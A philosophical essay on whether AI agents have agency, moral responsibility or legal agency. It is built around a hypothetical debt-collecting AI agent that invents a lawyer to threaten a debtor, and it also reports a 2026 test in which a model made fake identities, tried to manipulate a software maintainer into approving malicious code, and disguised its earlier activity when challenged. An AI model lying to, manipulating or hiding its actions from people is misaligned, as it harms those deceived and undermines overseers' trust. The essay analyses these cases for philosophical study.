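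The refrigerator example is a reminder that Ana's agent depends on her accounts, the developer's computers and the people who keep them running. But this dependence doesn't distinguish machines from people. Johnson and Noorman themselves point out that a human pilot, like an automatic pilot, functions only as part of a larger system.

Their next conception is acting for another, in which an agent is someone or something that performs tasks for others or represents them. Literary agents do this, and so does software that learns its user's interests and looks for news she might like. The conception also covers much simpler things. Johnson and Noorman draw on Bruno Latour, who described how machines take over work from people, as when a mechanism on a door replaces the porter who opened and closed it. They are willing to call an artefact a moral agent in this narrow sense when its task has moral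 consequences, as with a hospital machine that keeps a patient breathing.

They regard all talk of artefacts acting for people as metaphorical. The metaphor helps someone understand what a complicated program is for, but it can also hide differences between the program and a human agent. Tax software resembles an accountant in some respects, but a person who thinks of it as her accountant may expect it to do everything an accountant does.

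"Acting for" in this sense is much broader than surrogate agency, since it includes the mechanism on the door, which has no client whose wishes it must interpret and no choice about how to proceed. Tollon gives the example of online share trading. An investor used to telephone a stockbroker, who found a buyer or seller and carried out the trade. Now she enters an order on a website and computers do the rest, but she has to decide for herself what to buy, perhaps without anyone to tell her that it is a bad idea. So a machine can replace a surrogate and still be an ordinary instrument, because the user now makes the choices that the surrogate used to make. Ana's agent is different because it took over some of the clerk's choices as well.

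The remaining conception ties agency to autonomy, and Johnson and Noorman insist on distinguishing operational from moral autonomy. Even a refrigerator with a thermostat has operational autonomy, and a program that learns from experience may work independently in a wider range of conditions. They take moral autonomy to be the capacity to choose freely, and connect it with Kant's distinction between things that behave according to natural law and beings that act according to their conception of a law. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, while a clerk can think about the rule against lying and decide whether to follow it.

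Moral autonomy matters because of the principle that "ought implies can". If a being cannot choose how to act, telling it how it ought to act makes no sense. Johnson and Noorman hold that this capacity is the basis for holding people responsible and for giving them certain rights. Operational autonomy provides no such basis. A car that drives itself for ten hours without help has not thereby acquired a duty to anyone. (Tollon accepts the other two conceptions but thinks that the word "autonomy" causes needless confusion about machines.)

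People often begin by saying that software acts for them, then notice that it works on its own, call it autonomous and conclude that it is responsible for what it did. Johnson and Noorman describe this as a move from a metaphor to a claim about moral status. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019), in *AI, Agency and Responsibility*, find the same move in scholarly speculation and in fiction, where the influence that any object can have on events somehow turns into intentional action once AI systems start to act "on their own".

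### The traffic light and the officer

A traffic light can replace a police officer who directs cars with hand signals. Engineers and regulators install it to act on their behalf, and drivers stop and go as they did before. But Johnson and Noorman say that the light and the officer "are not morally the same". If the officer waves a lorry into a cyclist, people will ask him why he did it, whereas if the light shows green in both directions, they will ask who was supposed to maintain it.

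Johnson had made the comparison earlier, in a 2008 paper with Keith Miller. According to Tollon, that paper distinguishes scientific models, which have to represent how something in the world works, from operational models, which only have to produce a result. A trading program is an operational model because it has to make as much money as it can within its limits but doesn't have to think like a broker. If it makes the same trades as a broker, that shows it gets the same results, but not that it gets them in the same way. Johnson and Miller conclude that calling it a moral agent because of those results would reduce morality to functionality.

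One weakness of the crossroads example is that an ordinary traffic light does less than the officer. He can let an ambulance through or notice a child running after a ball, so part of the moral difference might come from this difference in function. A fairer test would use a light with cameras that handled ambulances and children as reliably as he does. We might trust that light more than the officer, but it would still be strange to say that it owed the child anything, or that it had let her down when a camera failed.

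The example shows that a machine can do a person's assigned task equally well without having the person's moral standing. Most evidence that AI agents can replace workers is about such tasks. The example does not refute the view that giving reasons, accepting criticism and changing one's ways are functions too, and that a machine that performed all of them would be the officer's moral equal.

### A role with nobody in it

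Johnson and Noorman argue that human and artificial surrogates differ mainly in what people delegate to them. A writer, for example, authorises a literary agent to find a publisher and work out the preliminary terms of a contract. Neither can list every step in advance, so the agent relies on her expertise and on what she knows of the writer's wishes, and the two can renegotiate their goals along the way. She is responsible for her decisions, and the writer can ask her to explain them. On Johnson and Noorman's view, people delegate tasks to artefacts but not responsibility, and leave room for variation only where nobody cares about it. A clock may be a few milliseconds out, but if its hands run backwards, we say it is broken and blame its maker.

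Ana's agent does not fit this description of artefacts. Its letters vary in ways she cares about, since some are honest and others are not. It is also awkward to say that the agent broke down when it sent the threat, because it was pursuing its goal by means that might well have worked. To call something broken, we need to know how it should behave, and Ana did not say in her instruction what a proper letter would be like.

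Everyone understands that a clerk who collects debts for a firm should not lie to its customers, even if his employer never mentioned it, because that standard comes with the role. We can apply the same standard to the AI agent's letter and treat the lie as a defect, even though no instruction ruled it out. Part of surrogacy can therefore survive without a person in the role, since there is still a principal, the agent still has some discretion, and the role still supplies a standard for judging how the agent used it. This also gives the proposal by Johnson and Powers a more definite purpose, because published standards for AI agents would settle in advance which uses of discretion count as faults.

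However, a standard does not create anyone who is bound by it. Every surrogate Johnson and Powers base their model on was a moral agent before taking the job. The clerk owed people honesty before Ana hired him, and the job gave him further duties to her. Without him, the rules of the role still describe good conduct, but nobody in that role owes it to the debtor.

A defender of the model could answer that this brings back the first-person point of view that Johnson and Powers wanted to do without, and that it shouldn't matter whether a surrogate has interests of her own if she puts them aside. But a lawyer who puts her opinion aside to argue for a client she thinks is wrong needs it again when he asks her to forge a document. She has to refuse, even if the forgery would serve his interests. The model shows that surrogates need not pursue their own interests at work, but they still need a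 point of view of their own, because the limits of the role depend on it.

Brey, who rejects the claim that artefacts are moral agents, identifies another loss. We can reason with people, persuade them or threaten them, but we can only build, redesign or remove a speed bump. AI agents fall between the two. Ana can tell hers in plain English never to invent a lawyer again, and its next letter will probably be more accurate. But it is much harder to say whether she has given it a reason or merely changed its input. If she told the clerk the same thing, she would clearly be giving him a reason, even if he ignored her.

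Johnson and Noorman accept that the boundary between people and artefacts could change as the status of either changes, with consequences for how we assign responsibility and rights. They defend keeping the boundary partly on practical grounds. People behave differently when they expect to be held to account, so making humans answer for artefacts should lead to better artefacts. Like the worry about scapegoats, this argument supports the practice of holding humans responsible but does not establish what AI agents are.

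### Ana's clerk and Ana's AI agent

Ana's clerk is a surrogate agent in the full sense. She authorised him to collect the debt, and he used his discretion badly by lying to the debtor. Working for her does not excuse him, because she could not waive his duty to be honest with the debtor. If he was trying to save the firm, his loyalty might explain the lie, but it does not justify it.

The AI agent is more than an instrument in one important respect, because it chose the wording for her, as the clerk did. Making such choices for someone is what a surrogate does, so we have reason to examine the letter as we would a clerk's. But the agent took over the clerk's work without taking on his duties, so it is at most a surrogate in structure.

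The difference matters most to the debtor. Suppose Ana had ordered the lie. A decent clerk would have refused, which would have protected the debtor even though the clerk did not work for him. An AI agent might also refuse, but that would depend on how its developer had trained it and how Ana had phrased the order.

In the original story Ana ordered nothing of the kind. The clerk would still have owed the debtor an honest letter, whether or not she read it before it went out. Now that he is gone, she is the only person at the firm who owes it. She can read the letters herself or limit the agent to wording she has already approved, but she can't count on a conscientious clerk to check them for her.

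## Do AI systems meet the conditions for agency?

Ana's AI agent chose the words of the letter, but a system can select one output over another without acting. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, and few people would call that an action. So it is unclear whether the AI agent did anything in the sense that the clerk did. Even if it did, whether it could have done wrong is a separate question, since a dog that steals food acts, but nobody expects it to justify the theft.

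### Five conditions for action

When Johnson denies that computers are moral agents, she relies on action theory, the part of philosophy that studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Every piece of behaviour has causes, even a sneeze, but only an action can also be explained by the agent's reasons. On her summary of the theory, behaviour is an action, and so open to moral judgement, if it meets five conditions:

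1. There is an agent with an internal state that consists of beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving her body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a "patient", a being that someone can help or harm.

The clerk who invented a lawyer meets all five conditions. He wanted the debtor to pay, believed that a threat would work and intended to make one. That led him to type a letter, which frightened the debtor.

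Johnson accepts that computers meet the last four conditions. A computer's internal states cause outward events, such as a change on a screen, and these events can hurt people, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. Ana's AI agent also meets these conditions, since its processing produced an email that frightened the debtor.

The dispute is therefore about the first condition, which requires that the internal states be mental states and that one of them be an intending to act. Johnson thinks computers meet neither requirement, but she considers the intending more important and complains that other writers neglect it. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. Because their beliefs and desires are the same, Johnson says John must have something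 more, an intending to act, and that it comes from his freedom. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious" but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

Some computer programs are also unpredictable, and people have suggested that this gives them a freedom like ours. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is like ours in the way that matters morally. That seems fair, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents. If we can't tell whether a computer has the right kind of freedom, we can't rule it out for all future computers.

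### Does acting require free will?

Tollon objects that Johnson's argument presupposes libertarianism about free will. Libertarians believe that people sometimes act freely, and that they can do so only because earlier events and the laws of nature don't fix everything that happens. Many philosophers reject this view, and Tollon points out that if moral agency depends on it, we have to settle whether human beings have free will before we can say anything about machines.

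He mentions less demanding accounts of autonomy, such as acting in line with one's aims or acting without coercion or manipulation. On these accounts, John acts freely if he shoots because of what he believes and wants and nobody forces him, even if his upbringing made the decision inevitable. Someone who holds this view will also doubt that Jack held back despite having the same beliefs and desires as John. Jack was probably more afraid of prison or less sure about Mary.

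Tollon's objection removes Johnson's reason for excluding every possible computer, but it doesn't show that any computer is an agent. A system can act in accordance with its aims only if it has aims, so we still have to ask whether it has mental states, which is the other half of the first condition.

### Representations and goals

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) illustrates this with the belief that there is a beer in the fridge. Seeing the beer normally causes the belief, and the belief, together with a desire for a beer, causes a person to go to the fridge. On this view, any state that does this job is that belief, whether it occurs in a brain or in a computer.

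The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply the same idea to agency. According to Köhler, they require a system to have:

- representational states, which "depict how things are in the environment";
- motivational states, which "specify how it requires things to be in the environment";
- the capacity to process both, so that it intervenes suitably when the environment does not match its motivations.

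Köhler argues that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program AlphaGo, probably meets all three conditions. It represents the state of the board, which it updates when its opponent moves, and it represents how to win at Go. Together, these form a representation of how to win from the current position. Its motivational state is the aim of winning, which shows in the moves it tends to make. It can also act on these states, because when the board is not yet in a winning state, it makes a move that brings the board closer to one.

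The same steps work for Ana's AI agent. It represents the situation in the text it works from, including the customer's file, the unpaid invoice and a record of the reminders. If it receives a message that the customer has paid, a competent agent will stop chasing him. Its goal is to recover the money. Ana gave it that goal, but she also gave the clerk the same kind of goal, and for a functionalist a goal counts if it now drives the behaviour. When two reminders failed, the agent tried something else, which is the kind of intervention List and Pettit have in mind.

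The whole system passes the test here, not the language model alone. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, say that a bare model keeps no trace of what it has processed except the text fed back into it. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers supply the equivalent of those notes when they add memory, planning and tools to a model.

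List and Pettit's conditions are easy to meet, as Köhler himself remarks. Even a thermostat has something like a representation of the temperature and a target temperature that it acts to restore. A functionalist can answer that agency comes in degrees and that AlphaGo Zero's states combine in far more complicated ways than a thermostat's. But if so, we learn very little about an AI system from the mere fact that it is an agent.

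Köhler calls an agent a "minimal agent" if it lacks the capacities that responsibility requires. Animals and young children are his standard examples. He also places present AI systems in this group, though he assumes rather than argues that they are not responsible.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, also takes a functionalist approach but concludes that existing AI systems do not act intentionally, because they have no mental states. The thesis covers language models and reinforcement learning systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learn from rewards. Semler considers the view that a system has beliefs if that is the best way to interpret its behaviour, and the view that beliefs are internal representations, and argues that present systems have no beliefs on either view.

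Since neither Köhler nor Semler thinks an agent must have a biological brain, they disagree largely about what these systems are like. Köhler's evidence is fairly thin because he infers AlphaGo Zero's internal states mostly from how well it plays. A functionalist also needs to know that states with the right functional roles produce the moves. Researchers could investigate this, so the answer may change as they learn more about the systems or as the systems change.

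### How stable are an AI agent's goals?

We explain people's actions by goals that last for a while and survive setbacks. A recent incident suggests that AI agents can have such goals, at least during a task. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reported how Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved in a cybersecurity test. Fourie (2026) summarises the incident in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one of them into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

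Fourie treats this incident as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goal it was given. Frightening the debtor would be an instrumental goal for Ana's agent. The incident fits List and Pettit's conditions well, because the model took several actions toward one end and adjusted when somebody got in its way.

It is much weaker evidence that the model has stable goals of its own. To test for these, researchers would have to give an agent the same task many times, change details that should not matter, such as the wording, and count how often it pursued the same end. They would also have to check whether anything carried over to a different task. A single incident, however alarming, can't establish this. Ana's clerk has goals that go with him from one job to the next, such as earning a living and being thought honest, whereas her AI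 agent's goal of recovering the money may disappear when she closes the invoice. The AI agent could still be a minimal agent, since List and Pettit's conditions don't require a goal to last for any particular length of time.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Jeff Sanders avoid the argument about mental states. Fourie reports that they use three increasingly demanding criteria. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a direct outside cause, and adaptable if it can change how it responds based on experience.

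Ana's AI agent is interactive, and it is autonomous in this weak sense because it proposes its own next step. Whether it is adaptable depends on what we count as part of it. If we count only the language model, the agent usually learns nothing from the debtor's silence, because using a model does not normally change the numbers inside it. If we also count its stored notes, it does adapt, since a note that polite reminders failed will affect the next letter.

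Floridi has more recently described systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". According to Barandiaran and Almendros, he means that they can act without outside direction, and that this requires no understanding. The phrase suits the many cases in which software takes over a clerk's task. But Barandiaran and Almendros think this notion of agency is too broad. A person acts when she reaches for her bicycle but not when the wind pushes her towards it, and they think a computer's output is not automatically more like the first case than the second.

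Floridi and his colleagues go further and call some of these systems moral agents. Powers notes that they don't require a moral agent to have intentionality or responsibility, so it can be "mind-less". If Ana's agent is a moral agent in their sense, it can be a source of harm in its own right, but this doesn't settle whether the debtor may blame it. Johnson objects to their method, which lets an observer describe a system at whatever level of detail suits the purpose. She argues that a description used to decide whether a computer is a moral agent must include the people who design and use it.

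### Bacteria and language models

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the view that thinking is just processing representations, though they accept that language models would count as agents if it were true. They start instead from living things and argue that an agent must meet three conditions, which they illustrate with a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

The first is individuality, which means that the system must produce or sustain itself as something separate from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism builds both its chemical machinery and the membrane around it. The second is normativity, which means that the system's own activity determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps it going, and poison is bad because it breaks it down, regardless of what anyone thinks. The third is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system itself must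 be the source of its interactions with its environment, as the bacterium is when it swims.

They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people have to build and maintain it, and because running a model makes no difference to the hardware. It fails the normativity condition because engineers set the measure of error that shapes its training. It can often find its mistakes if somebody asks it to, but does not otherwise detect them. It partly meets the asymmetry condition. It needs a prompt to start, but its output becomes part of its next input, which gives it some influence over where it ends up, especially when engineers have added tools and memory.

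The paper predates the newest AI agents, which run in a loop that lets them detect some failures without a person's help. This answers the objection that mistakes go unnoticed, but not the main objection, that the outcome doesn't affect the AI system. If the debtor never pays, Ana is worse off, but nothing happens to her AI agent.

It is less obvious that agency requires a system to be at risk of falling apart. A man who no longer cares whether he lives can still act, for example by posting a letter. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that people act to sustain not only their bodies but also a network of habits and commitments, such as those involved in being a philosopher. This reply makes the account more plausible for humans, but it ties agency less closely to metabolism, and a future AI system might maintain a network of habits without being alive.

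Their conditions describe a stronger kind of agency than List and Pettit's, so Ana's AI agent could meet List and Pettit's conditions but fail theirs. It pursues a goal that matters only to someone else. This is less of a defect in a surrogate than it would be in other roles.

### Agency as a social relation

All these tests treat agency as a property of the system. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that this is a mistake, and that it therefore makes no sense to say that AI systems have more agency every year. In their view, people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, and the attribution can vary with the observer. In one study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not.

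Timaite and Castelle's account of agency has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability, which they take from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman. Flexibility covers being able to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, entitled to act and obliged to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and found that all six included control and design, but only one included any form of accountability, which was obligation.

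Ana's AI agent would do well on flexibility, since it based its threat on how the debtor was likely to react. It would do badly on accountability, because nobody treats it as having a duty or owing an explanation. The clerk was both flexible and accountable. Engineers and the debtor can disagree about whether the software is an agent partly because the engineers are measuring flexibility, while the debtor wants somebody to answer for the letter.

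Timaite and Castelle also point out that companies have a motive to call their products agents, since the label could shift blame away from the companies. Like other worries about scapegoats, this is not evidence about whether the products are agents.

The social account cannot easily explain mistakes if it is taken as a complete theory of agency. Suppose the debtor thinks a clerk wrote the letter and calls the writer a liar, then learns that a machine wrote it. He will naturally say that he was wrong about the writer. If agency were only a matter of how people treat something, it is hard to see what he was wrong about. Timaite and Castelle could correctly say that he was wrong about whom he could call to account, but he can't call the machine to account partly because of what the machine is like. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point when they refuse to leave the status of AI systems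 to social convention.

### Could a computer have its own reasons?

A minimal agent might still be incapable of doing wrong. Powers argued in 2013 that some future computers could be moral agents in the full sense. He keeps the traditional view that an agent acts for reasons, and that reasons consist of intentional states, which are states about something, such as the belief that it is raining. He defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient.

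The difficulty is the word "own". Powers distinguishes external from internal intentional states. A shovel is about something in the external sense, because its designer had the human hand in mind. A sentence on a screen is also about something, but only because people gave the symbols a meaning. Internal states would have meaning for the computer and would cause its behaviour. John Searle, the best-known sceptic, argued that a computer only manipulates symbols by rules, so any meaning must come from outside.

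Powers replies that we would not find reasons among the electrical states of a computer, but that we would not find them among the states of a brain either. If scientists scanned a man's brain to explain his strange behaviour, the scan would not show him his reasons, which he would describe in terms of what he believed and wanted. We also have direct access only to our own reasons. Powers says he can think of no evidence we could have that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it.

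This puts the burden of proof in an odd place. We have no direct evidence that a thermostat's states mean nothing to it, but that is no reason to think they mean something. With other people, we have more evidence than their words, since their brains and histories are much like ours. Powers shows that a computer could have reasons of its own if human minds are entirely physical, but this doesn't help us tell when one does.

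Powers's definition also seems too broad. A toddler who hits her brother to get a toy acts from her own reasons and harms a moral patient. Powers agrees that small children are not moral agents, because they lack the necessary rational abilities, so his definition must leave something out. Elsewhere he says that moral computers would recognise other beings as separate from themselves and value them. Adding this condition would help to exclude the toddler, but Ana's AI agent has shown much less than it requires. The agent represented the debtor as someone who might pay, but we have no sign that it valued him.

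Semler argues that the missing abilities are responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and that existing systems have at most minimal moral competence. To respond to moral reasons, Ana's agent would have to avoid lying because lying would wrong the debtor. If it refused to invent a lawyer but would invent a court date, we would suspect that it had learned a rule about lawyers without understanding why the lie was wrong.

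### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Many people will feel that an AI system can't be an agent because it isn't conscious. One argument for requiring consciousness is about intentions. According to Fourie, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez held that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds to hold them, whereas we can only speak of a corporation "as if" it had intentions. The same would apply to an AI agent without consciousness. Another argument is about moral understanding. A being that has never felt fear may know that threats frighten people, but perhaps it can't understand why that matters, and it could apologise to the debtor without feeling any guilt.

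Powers rejects the requirement, arguing that a book can be about things without being conscious. But the book's meaning comes from its writer and readers, so that meaning is external by his own distinction. He needs an example of internal states without consciousness, and a sleeping person would be a better one. In a dreamless sleep, Ana still believes that the customer owes her money. Even this shows only that someone can have beliefs while unconscious, not that something that was never conscious could have them.

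Corporations may be another example. Fourie reports that List thinks suitably organised groups can be moral agents without any collective consciousness. If a company breaks its promise, people blame the company and may think it owes them an apology. But a company's members are conscious and can understand the complaint and feel ashamed on its behalf, whereas an AI agent has no members to do so.

Semler also denies that moral agency requires consciousness, but adds that a moral agent without it could not play certain roles in the moral community. The debtor, for example, might accept that an unconscious machine had wronged him and still find its apology worthless. But if Semler is right about which abilities present systems lack, those systems are not moral agents, whether or not they are conscious.

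### Can a designed agent be responsible?

It may seem unfair to hold Ana's AI agent responsible for being what its designers made it. Powers considers this objection when he imagines a computer that kills a man because of its own internal states. People will want to defend the computer by saying that others wrote its rules and that it could not have done otherwise. Fourie cites the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä among those who deny that robots, or groups of people, can be moral agents.

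Semler's thesis opens with a thought experiment in which an extraterrestrial called TJ arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people. A group of philosophers has to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. Semler asks whether it would matter if we learned that TJ came from biological reproduction, a laboratory or a magician.

If TJ understood our complaints, cared about them and changed behavior for good reasons, it would be strange to stop calling TJ a moral agent after learning that TJ came from a laboratory. None of us chose our genes or our upbringing either. A clerk whose parents taught him that only fools tell the truth is still to blame for his lies if he has become able to question what they taught him.

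However, design can interfere with that ability. Parents can influence a child's values but can't edit them directly, whereas a developer can retrain a model whenever its behaviour is inconvenient. A developer could also deliberately train a model to find a certain kind of lie acceptable. If the model had no way to examine and reject this view, we would have good reason to blame the developer and not the model. So having a designer does not by itself disqualify a system as an agent. It depends on how much the designer has fixed and whether the system can do anything about it, which we would have to establish case by case.

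### Legal agency without moral agency

Fourie thinks the long argument about moral agency has distracted people from the possibility that an AI system could be a legal agent without being a moral one. He distinguishes legal agency from legal personhood. A legal person can hold rights and duties, as a newborn baby does. A legal agent can also create, change or end them through its own actions, as an adult does when she signs a contract.

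His typology classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, whether the agent is an individual or a collective, and whether the agent is human. He sorts the eight resulting combinations by how widely people accept them.

| Nature | Agent | Example | How Fourie classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
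| Legal | Non-human collective | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral | Human collective | A nation with responsibility for past crimes | Contested |
| Legal | Human collective | A nation that owes reparations for them | Contested |
| Moral | Non-human collective | A corporation with moral obligations | Contested |
| Legal | Individual non-human | An animal, or an AI system with legal duties | Controversial |
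| Moral | Individual non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology is a moral agent. But he suggests considering legal agency for very capable systems whose behaviour is persistent, hard to detect and impossible to trace adequately to a particular human decision. Legal agency would supplement the responsibility of developers, owners and users, not replace it.

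Under the typology, an entity that fails the test for moral agency may still be an agent of another kind. A corporation can own property and be sued even if Velasquez is right that it has no real intentions. But the table includes very different kinds of questions. We would have to find out whether Ana's AI agent can understand a moral reason, while lawmakers would decide whether it can sign a contract in its own name, and they would need a purpose for allowing it.

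The difficulty of tracing an act to a person is, on its own, a weak reason to give an AI system legal agency, because lawmakers could instead require companies to keep better records or to pay damages regardless of fault. Fourie acknowledges that working out how to hold such a system accountable would be harder than giving it legal agency. For example, if a court fined Ana's AI agent for the letter, somebody else would have to provide the money.

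## When a machine acts for me, is the act mine?

Ana typed one sentence, and a customer later read a threat. Before asking whether she is to blame, we can ask what she did. She may have threatened the customer, had him threatened, or done neither. Philosophers and lawyers have tests for such questions, but they designed most of them for people who act through other people, so applying them to software requires some argument.

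### The accordion effect

We often do one thing by doing another. With one movement of his finger, a man may fire a gun and kill somebody. The philosopher Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because we can stretch a description of what someone did to include the effects or squeeze it to leave them out. In *What is the accordion effect?*, Fockner (2013) retells an example in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened a door, startled Paul or killed him.

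Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, argued that we can describe an action by its later effects without making those effects part of the action. He imagines a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. Moving her hand and killing the king are one action, described in two ways. Davidson also held that an action needs to be intentional only under some description. If a man empties his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, then spilling his coffee is his action, even though he didn't mean to spill coffee. The spill wouldn't be his action if somebody had jogged his arm.

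Davidson's rule that "an agent causes what his actions cause" seems to imply that Ana frightened the debtor, though Davidson was not writing about AI. She started the AI agent on purpose, the agent sent a letter, and the letter frightened him. She frightened him without meaning to, like the man who spilled his coffee.

The accordion effect doesn't apply to every verb. Davidson says that nobody can lie or cheat unintentionally. The same seems true of threatening, since a man who doesn't know he is alarming anyone may sound threatening but has not made a threat. So the accordion effect lets us say that Ana frightened a customer, and perhaps that she misled him, but not that she lied to him.

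Feinberg's own version depends even more on verbs. According to Fockner, the philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that it works only where the language has a verb for causing the result in question. English has "kill" for causing a death, but no such verb for causing an accident, as a driver might by running a stop light. Bratman found this restriction artificial. Fockner replies that Feinberg was using the accordion backwards, starting from ordinary verbs and uncovering the causal claims they contain, to show that we assign responsibility when we use them. If that is right, "Ana frightened him" is a mild accusation, and someone who says it should be able to explain why the fright traces back to Ana and not just to something in between.

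### Another person's choice

We usually stop calling an outcome a person's own act when someone else freely chooses to bring it about. Davidson imagines that Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. Jones certainly didn't shoot Clifford, and it is doubtful whether we should say that Jones killed him. We would naturally say that Jones had Clifford killed.

The best-known explanation comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. Suppose a man throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken, and an ordinary breeze spreads the flames until the forest burns down. The man burned down the forest. But if the flames are dying out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger burned it down, even though the cigarette was still necessary for the fire. Hart and Honoré thought that when we look for the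 cause of a harm, we trace it back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and normally no further. A person who acts by mistake or under duress does not stop the tracing in the same way.

They also distinguished causing an event from giving somebody a reason to act. A push makes a man fall whatever he thinks, but a bribe works only if he decides to take it. Jones gave Smith a reason, but Smith still had to decide, which is why saying Jones "had him killed" is a different accusation from saying Jones "killed him".

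Ana's clerk is like the stranger with the petrol. His lie was free, deliberate and informed, so the tracing stops with him. Ana didn't threaten the debtor, and she didn't have him threatened, since she never asked the clerk to do that.

Hart and Honoré's test extends fairly easily to AI agents, which they did not discuss. The AI agent selected the threat, and it may be a minimal agent, but we have little reason to think its choice was free and informed in the sense they had in mind. If it wasn't, the selection is more like the breeze, and we can trace the fright back through it to Ana, and also to the developer, who made a system that writes such letters.

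One difficulty with this is that Hart and Honoré also let an extraordinary coincidence stop the tracing. If a man knocks somebody down and a tree happens to fall on the victim and kill him, the man has not killed him. So it matters how unusual the AI agent's bluff was. If such systems almost never invent a lawyer, the letter looks more like the falling tree. If they do it once in every fifty letters, the bluff was an ordinary result of sending letters out unread. Ana probably doesn't know which is true, but her ignorance bears more on whether she is to blame than on whether the fright was her doing.

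The other difficulty is that things besides a free choice can block a redescription. If I start a chess program and it checkmates my opponent, I have not checkmated him, even though the program chose nothing freely. This is seemingly because "checkmate" describes a skilled performance, and the skill was not mine. "Frighten" describes only an effect, so we can say that Ana frightened the debtor while denying that she worded the letter or picked the threat.

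### Innocent agents

In criminal law, the doctrine of innocent agency applies to people who do harm through someone who doesn't know what he is doing. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains it with an old English case. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. Someone may be an innocent agent because he is under ten years old, is insane or lacks the guilty mind that the crime requires. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Krook quotes, compared such a person to a puppet, and whoever uses him counts as the perpetrator, not merely as an accomplice.

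The doctrine fits well with Hart and Honoré's test. The wife handed over the apple freely but did not know it was poisoned, so her act was not informed, and the killing is attributed to her husband.

Similarly, if Ana falsely told her clerk that she had hired a lawyer, and he repeated this to the debtor in good faith, she would have lied to the debtor through him. She could do the same with the AI agent by typing "lawyer engaged, filing on Friday" into the customer's file. The lie would be hers even if the agent chose every word of the letter.

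Krook suggests that if the law ever began to prosecute AI agents, those with criminal instructions might escape prosecution as innocent agents do. At present nobody needs the doctrine for this purpose. A user who orders an AI agent to make a threat is the one who makes it, whether the AI agent is an instrument, like a pen, or an innocent agent, like a small child. So we don't have to settle what AI agents are to say who acted when the user ordered the wrong. Krook says that such a user would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy, but "perpetrator" seems a better description, because there is no other person whose crime he could be assisting.

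In the original story, however, Ana ordered nothing wrong and only meant to be paid. Saunders meant to kill somebody, and the court could treat him as the killer because he had the guilty mind that his wife lacked. Innocent agency attributes the act to the person with the guilty mind, so it can't identify anyone when nobody in the chain has one.

### Speaking through a spokesperson

An act can sometimes be traced back to one party even though someone else freely chose to carry it out. If a spokesperson announces a company's new policy, the company has announced it, even though she chose to speak and chose the words. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig calls this proxy agency. Her announcement counts as the company's because she has the status of spokesperson, and she has that status because the people involved accept that she speaks for the company. If a passer-by without that status had read out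 the same statement, it would not have counted as the company's announcement.

*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) builds on Ludwig's account. An action by proxy consists of two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution, and both parties take part intentionally. The principal is the author of what the proxy does within her authority, while the proxy is the author of anything she does beyond it. Authorship also depends on how we describe the action. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a policy but leaves the wording to her, and she uses insulting language. The company announced the policy, but it may not be the author of the insults.

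This describes the clerk's letter well. Ana demanded payment through the clerk because she authorised him to demand it, but she did not authorise him to invent a lawyer, so that part of the letter is his own act.

The AI agent's letter is harder to describe, and Garcia-Godinez doesn't discuss a case like it. He requires a proxy to be an autonomous agent who accepts the role. A dog can't be its owner's proxy, because nobody can authorise it to do anything. Unlike a dog, Ana's AI agent can interpret an instruction and more or less stay within it, but it did not accept a role or the obligations that come with one. If it isn't a proxy, it can't be the author of the lie that Ana did not authorise. That lie may then have no author, though it does have one when the clerk writes the letter.

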